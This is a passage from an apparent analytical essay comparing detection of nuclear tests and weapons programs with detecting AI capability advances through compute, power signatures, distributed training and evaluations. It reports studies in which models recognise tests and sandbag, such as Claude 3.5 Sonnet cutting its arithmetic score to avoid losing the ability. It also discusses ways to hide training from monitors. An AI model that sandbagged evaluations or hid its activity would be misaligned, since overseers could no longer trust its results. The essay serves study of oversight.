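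The calcium showed how large a program the Soviet Union was planning. ORE could not have predicted the test date from it, but interpreting it correctly would have removed the main reason for expecting a delay until 1953.

### How the United States detected the test

When Lewis Strauss joined the Atomic Energy Commission in April 1947, he asked whether the military could detect a Soviet test from a distance, and learned that it could not. That September, General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the task to the Air Force. In a CIA journal, Doyle Northrup, the technical director of the new detection program, and Donald Rock later recalled constant arguments over money with a Pentagon research board, which cut an initial request for $30 million to $6 million. By 16 September 1949, when the program was already analysing debris from the Soviet test, the board had ordered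 it to stop further spending, and the chairman had to reverse the order.

The first sign of the test came on 3 September, when a weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filter papers that caught dust from the air. One paper, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the alert threshold of 50. Until the beginning of August the threshold had been 100, which this paper would not have reached, though a second paper from the same flight gave 153. All 111 earlier alerts had natural causes.

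Over the next two weeks, Air Force crews made 92 special flights and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. By 7 September chemists had found nuclear fission products in the first samples, which could have come from a bomb or a reactor accident. A bomb creates fission products all at once, while a reactor builds them up over weeks or months, and their proportions show when they formed. Samples from across the northern hemisphere had closely matching compositions and ages, which meant they came from a single large reaction in late August. Meteorologists traced the air back to Asia.

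Navy scientists later separated plutonium from rainwater collected on Kodiak Island, Alaska, and its mix of isotopes showed that it came from an explosion. Analysts also rechecked old sound recordings and found weak signals at two stations, which they used to place the test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and estimate its yield at about 20 kilotons.

Not all forecasters knew about the discovery yet. On 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, ORE produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

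### Official doubts and Truman's announcement

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a memorandum on 9 September about abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific. His first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to Burr's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. By 14 September most of the officials who knew of the evidence were convinced there had been one. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson was an exception, according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Johnson's deputy for atomic energy, William Webster, told him that 95 percent of the experts accepted that there had been a test, but Johnson sided with the other 5 percent and thought a Soviet reactor might have exploded.

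Webster had expected this kind of resistance. The proof depended on a complicated interpretation of indirect evidence and contradicted what most experts had predicted, so he had suggested that a panel of respected scientists review it. Bush chaired the panel, and Oppenheimer was a member. On 19 September the panel questioned the scientists who had analysed the samples, and concluded unanimously that the evidence was "consistent with" the explosion of an atomic bomb on 29 August.

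Truman still hesitated. According to notes by his aide George Elsey, filed with a draft of the announcement in the National Security Archive's *Statement by the President* (1949), he wanted to be sure, and he thought a second shock would be too much just after Britain had devalued the pound. Members of the Atomic Energy Commission urged him to speak before the news leaked, since about 300 people already knew. On 23 September he told his cabinet, and his press secretary gave reporters the *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), which announced evidence that "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." Hewlett and Duncan think Truman may have avoided the word "weapon" because he still had reservations.

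Truman certainly had doubts by early 1953, when, just after leaving office, he told a reporter that he was "not convinced" the Russians had the bomb. By then his administration had announced three Soviet explosions. Time's *EX-PRESIDENTS* also printed the reply of the congressional atomic energy committee, which said that intelligence had never had such clear-cut evidence. Specialists could settle the question from debris within three weeks, but a president could still doubt their conclusion.

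In Congress, Hillenkoetter defended the CIA's forecasts by saying they were off by "a few months". He was comparing the test with the earliest date the CIA had considered possible, mid-1950. The committee's chairman responded by reading out the date the CIA had considered most probable, which was nearly four years after the test.

Moscow, which had wanted to keep the test secret, responded to Truman by claiming that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. *How Long Has Soviet Had Atom Bomb?* (1949), a story in New Zealand's Grey River Argus, reported that American officials dismissed the claim. They said that the Russians were unlikely to have a bomb without testing it, and that American instruments would almost certainly have detected an earlier test. The officials were right that the claim was false, but both arguments were weaker than they sounded, because a state can build a bomb without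 testing it and the detection network had been running routinely only since that spring.

### Arsenals without a test explosion

The Hiroshima bomb used a gun-type design, in which a charge fires one piece of enriched uranium into another to form a mass large enough for an explosive chain reaction. Los Alamos engineers tested the components but never set off a complete weapon before the attack. *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* (Carr, 2020) reports that the scientists were certain it would work. They also had no enriched uranium to spare, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*. The hardest part of building such a bomb is producing the enriched uranium, so a state that has enough of it may need no test.

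South Africa chose the same design. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari Desert, and the government abandoned the site under pressure from the United States and other countries. The following year it adopted a three-stage strategy, described in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The government would first neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would consider privately telling the United States and other powers, in the hope that they would intervene. It would consider a public demonstration, perhaps an underground test, only if they refused. According to a South African document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the planned stock of seven devices was large enough to leave one for such a test.

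Foreign governments suspected that South Africa had a weapons program, but they did not know exactly what it had built. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had completed six devices and then dismantled them. The public had no proof that the arsenal existed until after it was dismantled. The Roanoke Times' *S. Africa Once Had 6 A-Bombs* (1993) described his speech as confirming "long-held suspicions". When reporters asked de Klerk about the 1979 flash over the South Atlantic, he denied that South Africa had ever carried out a secret test. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so international inspectors could compare his account with production records and the remaining uranium, and they found nothing to contradict it.

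Visits to Israel's Dimona reactor misled outsiders for several years. American scientists went there repeatedly in the 1960s and reported no sign of weapons work. Their hosts controlled what they saw, and they never found the underground plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel. By August 1974, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Israel had produced nuclear weapons, citing its uranium purchases, some of them secret, and its investment in an expensive missile designed to carry nuclear warheads. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the Sunday Times photographs of the plant and a description of its output. Experts who studied them concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Israel still has not acknowledged having nuclear weapons or testing one.

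Outsiders also recognised Pakistan's progress early. By 1983 the US State Department had what it called unambiguous evidence that Pakistan was working towards nuclear weapons. A 1985 law made American aid depend on a yearly statement from the president that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush made that statement through 1989, while the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm fighters in Afghanistan. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to repeat it, and most aid stopped. Pakistan exploded its first devices on 28 May 1998, in response to Indian tests that American intelligence had failed to predict. The explosions confirmed what specialists had believed for years. Until then, politicians could choose how to describe Pakistan's status, because it had the parts of a bomb but had not shown that the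 bomb worked.

### The false alarm over Iraq

American intelligence agencies made the opposite error over Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Saddam Hussein's government had restarted its nuclear weapons program and would probably have a bomb before the end of the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. After the invasion of March 2003, a mainly American team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country, with access to sites, documents and captured officials. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

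An earlier mistake helped cause this one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a much larger nuclear program than Western intelligence had realised. Iraqi officials had also repeatedly lied to the inspectors. Analysts were therefore ready to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. Iraq had destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without keeping proper records, so it had trouble proving they were gone. Saddam also wanted Iran to believe he might still have them.

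The main physical evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program was its attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy considered them poorly suited for this and pointed out that they matched the casings of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. In 2002 most of the agencies still counted the tubes as evidence because they believed Iraq had a hidden program. The biggest difference from the Bitterfeld case is that analysts in 1947 looked for another use for the calcium and could not find one, but discounted it anyway because they believed the Soviet program was weak.

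Inspectors were correcting the error before the war. They returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. He said that the tubes were probably for rockets, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

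### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the 1970s that presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The full program employed tens of thousands of people. American intelligence suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty but did not know how large or advanced the program was.

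Outsiders got their best clue from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the American government said publicly that a weapons accident might have been the cause, but some independent scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the likely day of the release. Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. The team published this result in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths.

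By then people from inside the program had revealed its size. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a network of laboratories and an effort to make plague bacteria that could resist antibiotics. American and British officials took his account to the Soviet leadership, which denied it. When the officials visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts evaded many of their questions. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed. That same year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, moved to the United States, where he described the program in greater detail.

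Western analysts had less to measure in the biological case than in the nuclear ones. A biological program needs no rare material like uranium, and the same fermentation tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. AI developers also use equipment with many civilian purposes. When outsiders can learn so little from a building and its machinery, they depend heavily on people who know what the work is for.

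Such people can also deceive. Before the Iraq war, American officials relied on an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, who said he had worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. American intelligence officers could not question him about it before the invasion, and he later admitted that he had made the story up. Pasechnik's account proved reliable, but his British debriefers could not know that from his insider status alone. Confirming it required site visits, Yeltsin's admission and a second senior witness, and took until nearly three years after he defected.

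## Why does an AI advance give off no comparable signal?

The energy of a nuclear explosion comes from the device working, so foreign seismologists can judge roughly how well a test went from the size of the tremor, as they did with North Korea's weak first test in 2006. Training an AI model also takes a great deal of energy, but training a bad model can take as much as training a good one, and the developer uses that energy before anyone knows whether the model will be good.

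### From chips to a finished file

A developer needs specialised chips and a building to put them in. The chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, which the building has to remove. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the load of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, at about 10 megawatts, or roughly one kilowatt per chip. Cooling that many chips takes large towers or water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In one test the paper cites, software searching satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A one-megawatt site uses the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

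All this equipment is in place before training starts. An outsider who finds the site learns how much computing the developer could do, but not what the chips are doing.

During a training run, the chips process a batch of examples, then exchange results so that every chip makes the same adjustment to the weights, and they repeat this cycle many thousands of times. They draw less power during the exchange, so the site's demand rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter on the site's supply could detect this rhythm. In simulations, the software recognised at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Most of the simulated methods of disguising the rhythm failed, and the most effective ones made training much more expensive.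 The researchers had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility to check these results against. The method also requires a meter at the site, so it would suit an inspector better than a foreign intelligence agency.

Even a correct detection leaves most questions open. Kimpson and colleagues point out that their software detects a repeating schedule, which other programs can also produce, including a model answering questions in large batches. Fine-tuning has a similar rhythm, usually a little slower. Total energy use is not much more informative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives only an upper limit on how much hidden computation a power record allows. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues think it should be possible to estimate a site's computation from its energy use, but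 perhaps only well enough to catch large treaty violations.

None of these measurements shows whether the model is learning. The chips carry out the same multiplications whether the adjustments improve the model or ruin it. A developer who trained a model on scrambled text would use about as much electricity as one who trained the same model on physics textbooks. Unsuccessful runs are also a normal part of development. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, explains that the team ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings, because theory gives little guidance on which will work. Someone watching the electricity supply could not have picked out the run that produced the final model.

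All this work produces a file. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes and fit on a single hard drive. The developers then test what the model can do, though the results can mislead even them. These tests use the chips in much the same way as answering customers' questions does. They are the closest equivalent to the Alamogordo test, because they are how the builders learn that their design works, but outsiders could not tell their physical traces from those of an ordinary working day.

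### The reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company made R1 by further training V3's base model, mostly with reinforcement learning. It has published both the method and the cost, so outsiders can work out how large a physical signal this major gain in capability produced.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The developers gave the base model problems with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, leaving aside a separate reward for laying out the answer properly. The software then compared each answer with the others in its group:

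A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r is the reward for one answer and A is its advantage over the rest. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Nobody showed the model how to solve the problems.

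R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Human competitors averaged about 38 percent. DeepSeek then trained R1 from the same base model, adding written examples and a second round of reinforcement learning to make its answers more readable and more useful outside mathematics.

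The cost became public in September 2025, when Nature published an updated version of the paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported a figure of $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek had spent on the base model. DeepSeek's accounts list 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for preparing examples and 41,000 for R1, or 147,000 in all, and assume a rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. For V3, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,788,000 hours on the same type of chip at the same price. The table converts these figures to power, using Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about one kilowatt per chip:

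| | V3 | R1-Zero and R1 together |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2,788,000 | 147,000 |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $5.58 million | $294,000 |
| Chips used | 2,048 | 512 |
| Running time on that many chips | 57 days | 12 days |
| Average power | about 2 megawatts | about 0.5 megawatts |
| Energy | about 2,800 megawatt-hours | about 150 megawatt-hours |

The reasoning training took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as V3 and drew about a quarter of the power. A developer in less of a hurry could have used fewer chips. The same work would have averaged about 200 kilowatts if spread over a month, or about 17 kilowatts over a year.

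Half a megawatt is too little to make a building stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and many other businesses use as much. Even V3's two megawatts are well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. DeepSeek's chips may have been in a larger data centre that satellites could see, but then the reasoning training would have been a small part of the site's power use.

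The R1-Zero run lasted a little over eight days. About four-fifths of the way through its training steps, the developers doubled the maximum length of the model's answers, and its performance jumped. The run used the same 512 chips before and after the change. Much of the chips' work was generating answers, which chips also do when serving customers, so the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for may be harder to find in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

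The $294,000 leaves out salaries, the base model and earlier experiments on a smaller one. Including them would make the figure much higher, but most of that spending came before the gain in reasoning and would not have helped an outsider tell when the gain happened. Other developers have devoted a larger share of their effort to post-training. *Olmo 3* reports that post-training took about nine of 56 days, or 16 percent of the time, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. By the same conversion, that cluster would have drawn about one megawatt. Leading companies may now spend far more on reinforcement learning than either of these teams did. If so, their biggest post-training runs would be as conspicuous as pre-training.

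### Gains that need less training, or none

A model can also learn from the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions written by an intermediate version of R1, and used them to fine-tune six existing open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the resulting models reasoned better than the ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same models. DeepSeek had already used outputs from its R1 series in the post-training of V3. That post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours in total, equivalent to less than ten hours on 512 chips.

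If the better model belongs to another company and runs on that company's servers, the company may notice an unusual number of questions. If developers run the better model on their own machines, no other company has a record of their questions. Scientific American reported that users had downloaded R1 from the website Hugging Face 10.9 million times by the time of the Nature paper. Any of them could fine-tune it on a specialised dataset, and outsiders would not know which of them had produced a more capable model.

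Using more compute per question can improve a model's answers without changing its weights. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME problem several times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 77.9 to 86.7 percent. The improvement is immediate, but the compute needed per question rises with the number of answers. From outside, a company that generates ten answers to every question looks like one with ten times as many customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that this computation can be spread over many small installations, each too small to detect, though together they might match one large site. But the largest models have usually needed many closely linked chips even to answer questions, and such clusters are easier to find.

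Developers can improve scaffolding, the software around a model, without training the model further. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that scaffolding and post-training can extend a model's abilities considerably, in ways its developers cannot fully foresee early on. Improving scaffolding mainly takes programmers' time, plus compute for testing. The evidence is source code and test results inside the company, and the company can install a new version on all its agents as quickly as any other software update.

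Copying a model's weights is the fastest way to obtain its capability. At one gigabit per second, V3's 670 gigabytes would take about an hour and a half to transfer. The owner's network records may show the theft, but the thief can skip training and needs only enough chips to run the model. Soviet spies in the 1940s could only shorten the work of developing a bomb, because engineers still had to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a device.

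### More capability from the same electricity

Developers also find ways to train equally good models with less computation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement (2025)* compares V3 with Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released a few months earlier. Llama took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, about 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and performed about as well or worse. V3 saved computation partly by using only part of its network for each piece of text, and by using less precise arithmetic where precision mattered little. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which also exclude earlier research, so the true ratio may be smaller.

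A gain in efficiency may begin as an idea in a paper or a few lines of code, and a developer can test it on small models before using it in the next large run. If that run uses as many chips as the last one, it produces a better model with the same emissions. Estimates based on another developer's experience therefore go out of date. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips in less than two months. At Meta's rate, the same number of chips would have needed more than a year and a half to produce a model as good. American analysts made a similar mistake when they judged the Soviet bomb program by its uranium supply.

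*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability was falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 chips in 2022 would have taken about 1,100 in 2024. Its power draw would have fallen from 10 megawatts, a scale at which satellites are good at detecting data centers, to about one megawatt, at which the building could be mistaken for a hospital. The estimate covers progress up to 2024, and the rate may have changed since.

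### Training at many sites

Developers have usually put the chips for a large run close together because the chips exchange so much data. Newer methods reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, which they can compress before sending. Rahman (2026), who also works at MIRI, concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that ordinary internet connections can be enough. Rahman argues that if every site is small enough, heat and electricity use will not reveal the run, and investigators will have to rely on network monitoring and visits.

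Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each doing the work of one with 100,000. By the conversion used above, each small site would draw about 5 megawatts instead of 100. A power meter at any of them might still detect the rhythm of training, but investigators would first have to find the building and get access to it. Rahman adds that even then, they might be unable to prove that the site belonged to a larger operation.

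Distributed training is less efficient because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and combining them loses some of what each has learned. Rahman's model suggests that a run of 10²⁵ operations, about half the estimated total for OpenAI's GPT-4, would cost roughly three times as much over ordinary connections as in one place. The losses grow with scale. A run ten times larger would need billions of dollars' worth of hardware and would produce a model only as good as one trained in a single data centre with about a fifth of the computation. These figures are extrapolated from smaller experiments, and better methods could reduce the losses.

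The size of the models that developers have trained across several sites depends on the connections between those sites. Google used its own fast network to train its Gemini models across several data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, but that it is unclear whether such methods can keep pace with the largest models. Rahman's more recent example, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion weights, only about a tenth as many as V3.

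Distributing a training run is similar to decoupling a nuclear test. In both cases, a state spends more to weaken the signal, and a larger project is harder to hide. But a decoupled explosion still happens at one moment, and a seismometer close enough to the site could record it. A distributed run produces many weak signals over weeks or months, and each can look like routine work.

### What a large data centre reveals

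The main objection is that the most advanced work still needs enormous data centres, which nobody can hide. Rahman accepts that a site large enough to train a leading model in one place cannot be hidden, because of its power use and size. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult, though not impossible, to conceal. R1 depended on a base model that had taken about 19 times as many chip-hours as R1's own training. A rival that tracked every large data centre would know where most of the computing power was and how fast it was growing.

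Developers with more chips can apply the same efficiency gains as everyone else, so Scher and Thiergart expect the most capable models to keep coming from those with the most compute. If a government mainly wants to know who could take the lead, large data centres will probably remain a good guide. They are less helpful if it fears a particular ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, because the compute needed for any fixed level of capability keeps falling. A developer can also download a free base model or steal one instead of training its own.

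The current picture of large sites is also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites containing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million chips to their owners, but not necessarily to a location. Epoch AI concentrated on the largest facilities, and intelligence agencies can presumably find more. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats such images as a supplement to stronger methods. Its proposals cover activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so they would not cover DeepSeek's reasoning training, which used 512 chips for less than two weeks.

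Finding a large site does not reveal when its owner makes an advance. In an hour and a half, a data centre with 100,000 chips can supply as much computation as DeepSeek reported using for all of R1's training, and in 28 hours it can supply as much as V3 took. Its owner could carry out many projects of that size each month while serving customers, without constructing anything new and with little change in the site's total power use. Satellite images can put an upper limit on how much computation the site performs, but they cannot show which runs succeeded or whether the best resulting model is better than the one the public is using.

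## Do developers know when a threshold is crossed, and is there one to cross?

The physicists at Alamogordo could see that their bomb worked. An AI developer must infer what a new model can do from test scores, experiments with people and the opinions of its staff, which may conflict. Several companies now set thresholds in advance, naming the abilities that would require them to take extra precautions. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's decisions during 2026 depended heavily on judgement, even though it had complete access to its own models.

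### How developers test for help with biological weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one for help with new kinds. Testing either directly would mean letting someone try to make a weapon, so testers use proxies, which are safer tasks that require some of the same knowledge or skill.

The easiest proxy to administer is a written exam. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent. The model could evidently answer questions that many experts could not, but an exam cannot measure how much a beginner could do with those answers.

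Trials with human users come closer. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked volunteers to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the document describing its tests, that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed an earlier version of the lower threshold. It therefore applied the corresponding safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed it.

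This rule is cautious. It gives the date on which the developer could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, which may be before the model crossed it or became dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

A written plan is also only a proxy, because laboratory work depends on manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the other group completed the core set of tasks, but the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have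 been due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that exam scores overstated what novices could achieve with 2025 models. But only about nine people finished the whole set, too few to reveal a moderate benefit, so the trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help at all. It also provides little evidence about Mythos 5.2, which came more than a year after the models it tested. Laboratory trials take months, so a developer preparing a release usually has to rely on exams, shorter trials and expert opinion.

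In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is especially reasonable for weapons nobody has invented yet, because testers have no established methods to compare the model's advice with, unlike for known weapons.

A developer can also misjudge its safeguards. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised its past risk rating for known weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests.

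### Why a low score can mislead

A model that passes a well-designed test without cheating has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may still have it if the testers were unable to bring it out.

One possible reason is that the model recognises the test. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Recognising a test affects the score if the model then behaves differently. Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and a document saying that developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored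 above 50 percent. Its score fell from 99 percent to 34 percent. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

Testers can look for signs that a model is strategically underperforming. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had an AI system review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote out during tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can inflate scores. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model. Reviewing written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

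Later training can also make an accurate score outdated. A mathematics test of DeepSeek's base model, for example, would have been badly misleading after little more than a week of reinforcement learning. The developer can repeat the test after each round of training, but once it has published the weights, it cannot control further training by others.

### How testing falls behind capability

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the delay between an AI system crossing a danger threshold and testers discovering it. They rank dangers on a single scale and assume that AI systems move up it over time. Each test checks for one level of danger. It can detect that level only if the system has reached it, and even then it may miss it. The testers' estimate is the highest level any test has detected, so it may be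 too low but never too high.

The probability that this estimate is no higher than some level ŷ is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from ŷ to yₜ

where yₜ is the true level and r is the sensitivity of the tests at each level. If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, the chance that testers have not yet noticed a crossing is e^(−kx), where x is how far the system has passed the threshold. With k = 0.5, this chance is 61 percent when the system is one unit past the threshold and 37 percent when it is two units past. With k = 2, the figures are 14 and 2 percent.

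In the paper's main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI advances by one unit in each time step. The delays in the table count only the crossings that testers eventually detect:

| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average delay in detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Less than 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
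| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 steps |

The last two rows represent testers who lacked the resources to build harder tests. If the threshold is beyond the well-tested range, the chance of missing it rises above 80 percent, no matter how good the easier tests are.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake of concentrating on the most severe dangers. Suppose the sensitivity is only 0.1 at levels below 6. The formula then gives an average estimate of only about 1.1 when the true level is 5. Once the system reaches the well-tested range, the estimate rises sharply, even though the system has been improving steadily. A sudden jump in test results may therefore come from a gap in the tests.

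The numbers are only illustrations, and the model leaves out false alarms. Real dangers also don't fall on a single scale, since a system may be good at designing a virus but poor at explaining how to grow it. Bova and colleagues add several human causes of delay. Competition draws money and time away from testing, and staff working to a deadline may dismiss the first warning as a false alarm, then look for new tests that justify the dismissal. American officials similarly explained away the calcium from Bitterfeld and kept their estimate of Soviet uranium.

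### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

The formal model assumes that someone has chosen a threshold and that crossing it matters. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this for AGI. In an essay in AI Snake Oil, they call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy", a comparison that is useful because it fails. The first bombs were easy to observe and had an immediate effect on the war and world politics, and they expect AGI to have neither property.

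They doubt that the effect would be immediate, because companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganise before a new technology changes the economy. This took decades with electricity and computers. They also expect no country to keep a long lead, because hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work in private companies and their knowledge spreads quickly. On the danger of people losing control of AI, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They therefore argue that no level of capability automatically takes control away from humans.

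Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the crossing of an AGI threshold would not be observable, based on what different definitions of AGI measure. Some definitions measure impact, such as OpenAI's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that meeting such a standard depends as much on the state of the world as on the AI system. For example, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They add that a laboratory can't reproduce all the complications of a real job, so nobody could confirm that a system met the definition until it was in wide use.

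Other definitions concern a system's internals, such as whether it really reasons or understands causes. Researchers have trouble observing these properties, so they test behaviour instead. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Developers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without the humanlike internals the tests were supposed to reveal. AI might also transform society while lacking some abilities that any toddler has.

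The most common definitions use behaviour itself, usually scores on standard tests called benchmarks. The objection is that developers can improve the scores without making the system much more useful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* supports this. In November 2026 the group tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of AI capability.

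Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can identify AGI only after seeing its effects, and that a company's announcement of AGI should not change what governments do. In response to the claim that AGI will be obvious when it arrives, they point to o3, which some experts considered a step change and others a marginal improvement. They suspect that these experts had different kinds of work in mind.

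The argument works well against AGI as a single, general threshold, but less well against narrow thresholds. A model that could guide a small group through making a virus would be dangerous without any change in the wider economy, and testers can at least state what they are looking for. The argument about slow adoption is also weaker for an AI company that uses its own model for research, since the company needs no outside customers and can start as soon as the model is ready.

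### Recursion as a possible threshold

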